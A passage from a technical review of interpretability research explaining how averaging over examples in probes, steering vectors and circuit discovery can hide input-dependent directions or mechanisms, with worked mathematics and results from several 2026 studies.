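The label follows the same pattern as XOR, so neither the rule nor the account type predicts it alone, and adding evidence from the two doesn't help. Suppose the rules contribute r₁ and r₂ to the score and the account types contribute c₁ and c₂. The two violations then score r₁ + c₁ and r₂ + c₂, and the two compliant cases score r₁ + c₂ and r₂ + c₁. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of contributions can give both violations higher scores than both compliant cases.

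A mean over tokens would have this limitation if the activations on the rule's tokens depended only on the rule and those on the case's tokens only on the case. But in a language model, activations on later tokens can also depend on earlier tokens. If the rule comes first, the activations on the case could contain the result of comparing the two, and a linear probe could detect it.

Sadhu and colleagues built 200 groups of this kind, with 800 combinations in total, and computed the labels from the numbers in the text. A bag of words was exactly at chance, as intended, and their original direction was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. Training new probes on the crossed data didn't help for Llama-3.2-1B. The best probe on a larger model had an AUROC of 0.670 and classified all four combinations correctly in 11% of the groups, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

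The crossed test is solvable. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.849 when it could reason step by step before answering, compared with 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token. This result comes from one prompt on a sample of 40 groups. The test is harder than many compliance questions because it requires finding the right limit and comparing it with a number, so a detector could fail it and still respond to simpler differences between rules.

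Latent Policy Guard, a separate model designed to apply whatever policy the user supplies, did little better on the crossed test, with an AUROC of 0.535. Sadhu and colleagues also gave it lists of policies and asked for a verdict on cases that violated one of them. It identified the right policy in 91% to 95% of cases. But when they replaced that policy with its permissive counterpart, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of the cases it had flagged.

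## Steering vectors averaged over examples

Most steering vectors are differences of means. When the examples come in pairs, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, researchers subtract one example's activations from the other's in each pair and average the differences to get the steering vector v. They then add αv to the model's activations, where α sets the strength. The same v can work for every input only if the property that differs within the pairs shifts activations in roughly the same direction in all the examples.

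### How much a mean direction loses

Take K directions of length 1, with the same cosine similarity c between any two. The squared length of their mean m is the sum of all K² dot products, divided by K². K of these products pair a direction with itself and equal 1, and the other K(K − 1) equal c, so

‖m‖ = √((1 + (K − 1)c)/K)

The dot product of m with any one of the directions is (1 + (K − 1)c)/K, which equals ‖m‖². Dividing by the length of m shows that the cosine between m and each direction is ‖m‖. The table gives this cosine for several cases.

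| | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 directions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 5 directions | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 20 directions | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The mean of five orthogonal directions of equal length is less than half as long as each of them, and only 20% of its squared length (0.45²) lies along the direction that suits a given input. A larger α restores the lost length, but it also enlarges the part along the other four.

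If the pairwise cosines differ, the formula still holds with c as their average, and ‖m‖ is the average cosine between the mean and the directions. No other single direction has a higher average cosine with them, even when that average is low, because their average dot product with a unit vector u is m·u, which is largest when u points along m.

### Five clusters in each visual task

In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured these cosines in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They used questions about spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. For each question, they averaged the activations over the tokens of a correct answer and subtracted the same average for an incorrect one. They then sorted the questions of each kind into five clusters by the activation at the end of the prompt. They represented each cluster by its medoid, the example with the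 smallest total squared distance to the others in the cluster.

The third column of the table applies the formula to their pairwise cosines.

| Task | Average cosine between medoid directions | Highest possible average cosine with one direction | Average cosine with the global mean | Range over the five clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.58 | −0.11 to 0.84 |
| Counting | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.06 to 0.90 |
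| Distance | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Depth | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.52 |

The measured averages are all somewhat below the limit, as expected, because the global mean covers all examples and so gives more weight to large clusters and long difference vectors. The averages also hide two different patterns. For relations and counting, four clusters roughly agree with the mean and one does not. In the outlying relations cluster, adding the mean pushes activations slightly in the wrong direction. For distance and depth, the mean is a mediocre fit for every cluster.

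Chen and colleagues conclude that the clusters need conflicting directions, but low cosines alone don't establish this, because each medoid direction comes from a single noisy example. If every difference vector were the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and independent noise of length 3, two of them would have a cosine of about 0.1, not far from the values for distance and depth. Yet the mean of 500 of them would have a cosine of 0.99 with the shared vector, so averaging would be the right method.

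The clusters are also weak evidence, since the algorithm returns five clusters from any data when set to find five. The Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of cluster quality, showed that the combined spread of a cluster and the one least separated from it was about twice the distance between their centres.

### Noise or a changing direction

Measuring the same input several times can separate noise from a real change of direction. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, did this for 20 concepts, such as an apathetic tone or a habit of explaining everything through cooking. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. They then calculated γ, the average cosine between difference vectors from the same question but different prompt pairs, and λ, the average cosine between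 difference vectors from different questions.

If γ is low, the prompt pairs disagree even about a single question, and better prompts may help. If γ is high and λ is low, the prompt pairs agree on each question, but the direction they agree on changes from question to question. Robertson and colleagues summarise this in a ratio they call concept granularity:

G = γ/A

where A is the average cosine over all pairs of difference vectors. Only 0.8% of these pairs share a question, so A is almost equal to λ.

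Two concepts can have the same A for different reasons. When γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.4, G is 1, and the disagreement is noise that averaging removes. When γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.4, G is about 2. Averaging many prompt pairs would then give each question a clear direction of its own, but the directions for two questions would have a cosine of only λ/γ = 0.5. By the averaging formula, the mean over many questions would have a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with each question's direction, or 1/√G in general.

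Robertson and colleagues steered three models of 2 to 70 billion parameters and used a language model to judge the results. Concepts with higher granularity scored lower at their best setting (a correlation of −0.46) and took more trials to get close to it (0.44). Correlations of that size account for only about a fifth of the variation between concepts, so high granularity suggests that a concept may be harder to steer but doesn't reliably predict it.

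They also identify removable errors, one of which comes from difference vectors of unusual length. For example, if four vectors of length 1 point along (1, 0) and one of length 10 points along (0, 1), their mean has a cosine of 0.37 with the majority direction. Scaling all five to length 1 before averaging raises the cosine to 0.97. When the prompt pairs fall into distinct groups, Robertson and colleagues cluster them before averaging. These remedies helped mostly with low-granularity concepts, as one would expect if high granularity reflects a real change of direction.

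They argue more broadly that a single vector often works but is hard to find, because the best layer differs between concepts. They ranked layers by A and searched only the top 15. Reaching 95% of the best score then took 8.2 trials on average instead of 13.7, with almost no change in the final score. However, restricting the search noticeably hurt the result for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

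### Choosing the direction by input

If the right direction depends on the input, a researcher can keep several vectors and choose between them. Chen and colleagues store the 20 medoids from their four tasks. For a new question, their method finds the three medoids whose prompts have the most similar activations and adds a weighted sum of those clusters' directions, giving closer medoids more weight. Each cluster's direction is mainly a blend of the medoid's difference vector and a smoothed version of it. An extended version, MAST-PR, also uses a probe to recognise the type of question and adjusts the directions accordingly.

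The table shows the average accuracy on the four tasks in LLaVA and in a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| Random direction of matching length | 52.3% | 77.1% |
| Mean of the difference vectors | 49.7% | 77.4% |
| ACT, an earlier cluster-based method | 51.1% | 77.5% |
| MAST | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| MAST-PR | 76.1% | 82.3% |

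In LLaVA, steering with the mean vector did slightly worse than steering with a random direction. MAST's accuracy fell to 39.5% with a single cluster but only to 67.7% without the smoothing, so most of its gain came from choosing among several clusters. That gain is better evidence than the cosines that different clusters need different directions, because vectors computed from a few examples would hardly help if they were mostly noise.

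Clustering alone does not explain the result, since ACT also uses clusters and barely improved on no steering. The comparison may also understate how well single vectors can work. Chen and colleagues tuned each baseline's strength, but they chose the layer by scanning for the largest gain from MAST. Robertson and colleagues' results suggest that a single vector might have done better at another layer. The benefit also disappeared in a control where Chen and colleagues built the vectors by contrasting instructions instead of correct and incorrect answers.

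### Matching clusters without pairs

Chen and colleagues had a correct and an incorrect answer for each question. Often a researcher has no such pairs, only a collection of texts without the property (A) and another with it (B). In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) handle this case with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. If the two collections form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the optimal way to move A onto B is to shift every point by the difference of means. Ordinary steering is therefore optimal under that assumption, and their method, CHaRS, relaxes it by allowing several clouds.

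1. Sort the activations in A and in B into K clusters each, with centres aᵢ and bⱼ.
2. Match the clusters. A table P lists how much of cluster i in A goes to cluster j in B. Its rows and columns must add up to the cluster sizes, and the method looks for a low total squared distance between matched centres. An extra term favours spreading each cluster over several partners, which makes the calculation more stable.
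3. For a new activation x, average the shifts bⱼ − aᵢ, giving more weight to clusters near x:

shift(x) = Σ Pᵢⱼ k(x, aᵢ)(bⱼ − aᵢ) / Σ Pᵢⱼ k(x, aᵢ)

with k(x, aᵢ) = exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/2σ²). The width σ controls how quickly a cluster's influence falls with distance. If σ is very large, all clusters count according to their size and the shift is again the difference of means, however the clusters were matched.

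For example, let A contain equal numbers of casual emails centred at (0, 0) and casual essays centred at (10, 0). Their formal versions in B are centred at (0, 2) and (12, 0). The matching that minimises total distance pairs emails with emails and essays with essays, so the shift is (0, 2) for emails and (2, 0) for essays. The difference of means is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each shift. With σ² = 50, an email at (0, 0) gets the shift (0.54, 1.46), which has a cosine of 0.94 with the email shift (0, 2).

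The matching relies on each cluster's counterpart being nearby. Suppose that, along one axis, the property moves one group from 0 to 4 and another from 1 to −3. The squared distances total 32 for the true pairs and 18 if the partners are swapped. The method would therefore choose the swapped pairs and estimate shifts of −3 and +3 instead of +4 and −4, so both groups would move the wrong way.

Abdullaev and colleagues found that CHaRS had a modestly stronger effect than a difference of means in their main test, on refusal in seven language models. They also report that CHaRS led to less toxic text than earlier methods, without reducing fluency or performance on other tasks, and gave better control of style in image generation.

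### Regions with their own directions

CHaRS uses clusters only to describe two collections chosen in advance. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the whole activation space into regions, without any labels. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s. In region k, an activation has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's mean, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which activations in that region vary, z holds the amounts of each, and ε is noise. Taking all regions together, the probability density of an activation is

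p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here πₖ is the region's share of the data, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances in each dimension, and N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance. The model combines a mixture of regions with additive mixing inside each region.

The share of the sum that comes from region k is the probability that x belongs to that region. The most probable region may not be the one with the nearest mean. Take two equally common regions with means (0, 0) and (5, 0) and noise of variance 1 in both dimensions. The first region also varies along the horizontal axis, with W₁ = (3, 0), and the second along the vertical axis, with W₂ = (0, 3). The point (3, 0) is closer to the second mean, but the model assigns it to the first region with 82% probability because points in that region vary more horizontally.

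Within each region, the data determine the subspace but not the individual directions, because rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves WₖWₖᵀ, and therefore the fit, unchanged. The factorization X = WH has the same problem.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each. The mixtures had roughly 1,000 to 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as films, and their directions separated genres. Others covered a single token, such as "National", and their directions reflected its context. With more regions, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000. The size of a "natural" group therefore depends on both the model and the number of regions the researcher chooses.

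To steer, they move an activation part of the way towards a region's mean:

x → (1 − α)x + αμₖ

This method moves every activation towards the same point, so the direction of the change depends on the input, unlike when a fixed vector is added. It also removes part of what was specific to the input, and at α = 1 nothing of the original activation remains. In most settings, it steered better than SAE latents, typically doubling a score that combined how coherent the text was with how well it expressed the intended concept. In tests of locating the parts of an activation that carry a given piece of information, the mixtures beat a strong method trained with labels on five of the eight tasks, and were often competitive with the best such method.

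### Splitting one vector into several

Clusters or regions suit examples that differ in kind, but a single example can also combine several changes. A medical answer, for instance, might differ from an ordinary one in vocabulary, caution and use of evidence. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) treat a steering vector as an additive mixture of such changes and try to separate them.

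The method first pairs each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in a batch from the negative texts, and takes the difference. This step removes some composition effects because it would tend to pair code with code and prose with prose. The "deception direction" that partly detected code would then lose most of its code component. The benefit depends on how much the two sets of texts overlap. If a token has no close counterpart in the negative texts, the difference also includes features unrelated to the target concept.

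They then train an SAE on the difference vectors instead of on the activations. The SAE has few latents because they expect few kinds of change. It has no constant vector, so it rebuilds every difference vector entirely from the latents' directions. To find out what each direction does, they steer the model with it and ask a language model to describe how the answers changed. Other judges keep the directions that are relevant to the positive texts, have the described effect on new instructions and don't duplicate one another.

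Hiramatsu and colleagues tested this in two models, at two depths, on two contrasts: medical question answering versus general instructions, and unsafe versus safe answers. They report that the resulting directions had consistent meanings and distinguishable effects on the model's answers. The filter partly guarantees this result, since it keeps only directions that judges consider distinct. The "unsafe" vector also contained components related to refusal, and a further test showed that these affect behaviour. Steering with the whole vector would therefore change more than one thing.

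The number of latents is hard to choose here. As in the tests with known features, an SAE with too few latents can merge changes that tend to occur together, and a merged change could still pass the filter if its effect were consistent.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

So far, different directions have seemed to call for different steering vectors. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Language models decline requests for many reasons, such as when a request is harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, or when it treats the model as a person. Joad and colleagues calculated a separate difference of means for each of eleven such categories, using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones per category.

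In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were almost orthogonal. They formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for unclear requests and those beyond the model's abilities. Sampling noise does not explain the differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. (Samples from the smallest categories must have shared many prompts, but the larger categories were just as stable.)

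They then steered the model towards refusal with each direction and counted refusals on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 benign ones. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse nearly everything, which left little room for the results to differ, so lower strengths are more informative. The table gives refusal rates for six of the directions, first on prompts the model should refuse and then on benign ones. The last column gives the most common form of refusal in a separate test with 25 prompts per direction.

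| Direction learned from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | limits of the model (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 91%, 38% | 95%, 69% | limits of the model (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | request unclear (76%) |
| Help with crimes | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% | safety or ethics (88%) |
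| Hate speech | 98%, 65% | 100%, 100% | safety or ethics (72%) |
| Unqualified professional advice | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | safety or ethics (100%) |

At strength 30, the safety directions cause far more refusals of benign prompts than the directions in the other cluster, but the difference is mostly in potency. At strength 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person gives almost the same pair of rates as the crime direction at strength 30. Joad and colleagues conclude that all eleven directions act like one control that trades correct refusals against unnecessary ones, and the table broadly supports this.

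This result is geometrically possible. If each direction is the sum of a shared component and a component of its own, all at right angles and each of length 0.71, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5 but push equally far along the shared component. If only that component determines whether the model refuses, the directions will have the same effect on refusal rates. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAE latents, with a core of latents active for all eleven categories and others specific to a few. A cosine of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that two directions have different effects, just as a difference in structure between circuits doesn't show that they differ in function.

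Whether the directions differ in function also depends on what the researcher measures. In Gemma, they have nearly the same effect on refusal rates but produce different forms of refusal. The difference in form was weaker in other models. In Llama-3-8B, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds, and these made up only 48% of the responses.

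Some of the geometric difference may come from the topics of the prompts rather than from refusal. The benign prompts for ten of the eleven categories came from the same pool, so each of those directions also includes the difference in topic between the category's own prompts and that pool. For example, questions about a model's feelings differ in topic from ordinary requests, whether or not the model declines to answer them.

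## Circuits averaged over prompts

Circuit discovery also averages over examples. For each prompt, researchers estimate how much every connection in the network matters, then average these estimates to get one circuit for the whole set. If the network handles some prompts differently from others, that circuit can combine parts of several mechanisms. But circuits can also differ when the mechanism is the same, so researchers need to test whether a difference between two circuits reflects a difference in mechanism.

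### How circuit discovery works

Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and the MLP blocks that contain its neurons. An edge connects two nodes if the earlier one's output feeds into the later one through the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million.

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the answer. For "10 + 50 =", this could be "27 + 13 =".
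2. For each edge e and prompt x, calculate a score s(e; x). This is the effect on the model's answer of replacing the signal along that edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt. The replacement is a form of ablation. Testing every edge separately is slow, so many methods estimate the effect from gradients.
3. Average each edge's scores over the n prompts:

s(e) = (1/n) Σ s(e; xᵢ)

4. Keep the edges with the highest averages, adding more until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour.

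The last step needs a measure of faithfulness. A common one is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the scores that the model gives to the correct and the incorrect answer. C is the circuit with everything else ablated, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. If m is 6 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. It can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and it can fall below 0.

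Researchers usually accept a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, applies the same procedure to whole components instead of edges. It averages each component's score over 500 prompt pairs, then adds the top-ranked components to the circuit until faithfulness reaches 0.85.

The average in step 3 can hide an important edge. Suppose one edge scores 1 on 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.05. An edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt ranks higher, even though it has little effect on any of them. Scores of opposite sign can also cancel across prompts, and ranking the averages by absolute value doesn't undo the cancellation.

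### Two tasks in one circuit

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how circuit discovery works when it mixes prompts from two tasks that a model solves in different ways. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which a prompt says which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of the boxes. They ran circuit discovery on Llama-3.1-8B with 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, or 300 from each. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, and they tested it on 200 new prompts per task.

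| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

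Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also occur in both single-task circuits, 15% in just the arithmetic circuit, 55% in just the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. This suggests that the mixed circuit mostly combines parts of the other two, with little sign of a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges seem unnecessary, at least when the binding edges are present, which left room for a second mechanism.

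High faithfulness shows that a circuit contains enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that all the prompts use the same part of the circuit, because a circuit can include edges that matter for only some prompts without lowering its score. The full model, for example, has a faithfulness of exactly 1 on every task. Limiting the circuit's size makes it harder, but not impossible, to include several mechanisms.

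With the same discovery method, Rai and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks. No mixed circuit had a faithfulness below 0.46 on either of its tasks. One pair in GPT-2 small combined sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list, with indirect object identification, in which it is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to name the recipient, Mary. The sequence circuit had a faithfulness of −0.47 on the recipient task, while the mixed circuit had 0.63 on both tasks. The mixture didn't have to be even, since the mixed circuit did as well on the recipient task as the circuit made for that task alone once the task made up 40% of the prompts.

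Some pairs were less clearly separate to begin with. In Llama-3.1-8B, the binding circuit already had a faithfulness of 0.50 on the recipient task, so it is less surprising that one circuit covers both.

How tasks mix also depends on the method used to find the circuit. With a cruder gradient estimate, the circuit found from an equal mix of arithmetic and binding prompts had a faithfulness of 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on binding. Testing the tasks separately shows that this circuit serves only arithmetic. The average of the two scores, about 0.4, could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre circuit that serves both.

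### Variants of one task

Researchers rarely combine arithmetic and entity binding in one dataset. A more likely problem is that prompts for a single task need different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues looked for this by writing 32 variants of their four tasks. For example, a prompt could include two people or three, use names or "Person X", or contain a question about the first or the eighth object in a list.

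They found a circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests between pairs that differed in only one respect. If Cᵢ is the circuit for variant i, its shortfall on variant j is

Δ = f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j)

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, which is typically about 0.06. The table shows the results for 136 pairs in three models.

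| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. A third possibility is that one circuit captures the same mechanism better than the other does. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rai and colleagues compared recipient prompts that mention the giver first with prompts that mention the recipient first. The giver-first circuit had a faithfulness of about 1 on both variants, and the recipient-first circuit had 0.85 on both, including its own. This counts as a one-way transfer, but the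 scores are not evidence of two mechanisms.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence. Four come from the recipient task, and three of those compare names with letter labels, one in each model. The other three compare positions in the binding task, and all involve the last position in the list.

These failures are milder than those between tasks. The transferred circuits had faithfulness scores between 0.39 and 0.96, compared with −0.17 for the arithmetic circuit on binding. A circuit for the eighth position scored 0.96 on prompts about the third, which counted as a failure because the third position's own circuit scored 1.08. The threshold also accounts only for variation in the test prompts and treats the circuit as fixed, although discovery on a fresh sample of prompts could return a different circuit with a different score.

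### One circuit per cluster

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging. Their method takes the idea of clustering one neuron's inputs by their causes and applies it to the whole network.

1. Score every edge on each prompt, as before, but don't average the scores.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists to 20 dimensions with PCA and sort the prompts into clusters.
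4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster separately.

Any division of the prompts produces several circuits, which will differ somewhat by chance. As a control, Rai and colleagues also split the prompts at random into the same number of groups of the same sizes.

The method worked well on mixtures of tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the method had no access to the task labels. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the sequence clusters had high faithfulness on sequence prompts and close to zero faithfulness on almost all recipient prompts. Circuits from the recipient clusters showed the reverse. Circuits from the random groups, which contained both tasks, were faithful on both.

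Within tasks, the results were clear only for the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. At least 87% of the prompts in these pairs fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The clusters' circuits divided clearly between the two variants in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, compared with two of the seven in the random control. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

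For variants of one task, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the true number of variants, because their automatic rule typically chose ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. A researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know the true number.

A clean separation between clusters also does not show that their mechanisms differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, but the circuit for each variant works on the other without loss. The clusters are therefore best treated as hypotheses, as Rai and colleagues recommend.

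Clustering also assumes that the prompts are a mixture of groups. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models recall facts by adding contributions from several independent mechanisms. Sorting the prompts can't separate mechanisms combined by this kind of additive mixing.

### Different circuits, same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem. Their circuits looked specialised for different kinds of input but did nearly the same thing on all of them. The researchers call this phantom specialisation.

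Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The conditions differed only in how frequent the words were in the models' training data. Four conditions each used one frequency band, with 703 lower-case words per band matched for length, and a control drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers took three independent samples per condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

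They used ACDC rather than ranking edges by an average score. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the model's output. They measured the circuit's accuracy, which is the share of prompts on which its top prediction is the target word.

The table compares structure with function. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them.

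| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different conditions share little more than a third of their combined edges, and two circuits from fresh samples of the same condition share hardly more. Most of the variation comes from the extraction, so the low overlap between conditions is not evidence of strong specialisation. This variation has almost no effect on accuracy. A circuit does about as well on another sample from its own band as on the sample that produced it, with a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02.

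Word frequency has a small effect on circuit structure. The differences between the two overlap columns are statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also had more edges than circuits for common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested which edges were enough to perform the task. Edges that occurred in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges common to all five conditions recovered only 67% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. If the model has several equally good routes for a signal, ACDC may keep a different one each time, and few edges will appear in every circuit.

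The larger core is good evidence that the circuits have a lot in common, but it doesn't rule out a mixture. An edge that mattered only for the two rarest bands could still qualify if it also appeared in the control circuit, since the control contains words from every band.

Another test added each condition's "band-specific" edges to the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by 73 points on the others. These edges are supposed to be unique to one condition, but in all five models the gain equals the entire accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably include some that two, three or four conditions share, which would make the large gain on other conditions less surprising.

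### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

A negative result is convincing only if the method can detect specialisation when it exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt was a cue either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. These ablations, run before any circuit discovery, confirmed that the two rules used different components.

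The same procedure then found a clear difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. On the other rule's prompts, a circuit chose between the two rules' answers with 58% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two fully separate mechanisms, though it may not detect a subtler division in a model trained on ordinary text.

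The transfer test also has limited statistical power. The smallest own-band advantage it has an 80% chance of detecting is 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models, so the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remainder to their ablation method, which replaces signals with ones from a corrupted prompt. When they set the signals to zero instead, the advantage almost disappeared, but the three largest models also fell to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage. When they used average signals, the advantage was no longer significant, although it grew to between 5 and 7 points in those three models. There may therefore still be a small real difference.

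The averages in the table may also understate differences between distant bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands had 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits for the more common bands had 71.7% accuracy on the rarer ones. The mean of the two is about 82%, six points below the circuits' average of 88% on their own conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges needed for common words.

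They also swapped activations between prompts, including prompts from different bands, at the position where the model predicts the answer. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be complete. They therefore show that the bands end in the same format, but give less evidence about how the model computed the answer.

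A second task, in which models chose between "is" and "are" to agree with subjects of varying word frequency, gave similar results. The own-band advantage was at most 1.9 points and significant only in Pythia-410M, and the edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But the asymmetry between rare and common words did not carry over, and in four of the five models it reversed.

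Bayat Makou and colleagues limit their conclusion to one family of models, two tasks and differences in word frequency. The edges in their circuits connect whole components, and each edge is included or excluded for all token positions at once. The circuits therefore would not show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions or send different features through it.

### How both results can hold

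Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template and the rule fixed and changed only the words, whereas Rai and colleagues changed how many people a prompt mentioned, how it referred to them, or which item it asked about. A model could plausibly need different computations for the prompts in the second study. Finding the eighth object in a list may require a computation that finding the first does not, while copying a rare word follows the same rule as copying a common one.

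The studies' results agree where they overlap. Sequence completion is nearly the same task as copying a word, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M on prompts without the ten unrelated words, and the circuits for short and long prompts still transferred well. Copying may have one main mechanism.

The methods also differ, which could explain some of the failed transfers. Rai and colleagues relied mainly on gradient estimates. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used gradient estimates to build circuits as small as their ACDC circuits, accuracy in the four larger models was at most 15%, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC. A circuit that leaves out much of a mechanism might fail on a new variant because a missing edge matters more there.

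Both studies show that the overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether they function alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for sums of two and three numbers have an overlap of 0.36 but transfer perfectly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the binding circuits for the third and eighth positions overlap more, at 0.46, but do not transfer in either direction. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transfer only one way. Even circuits from two halves of the same dataset have an overlap of only 0.58.

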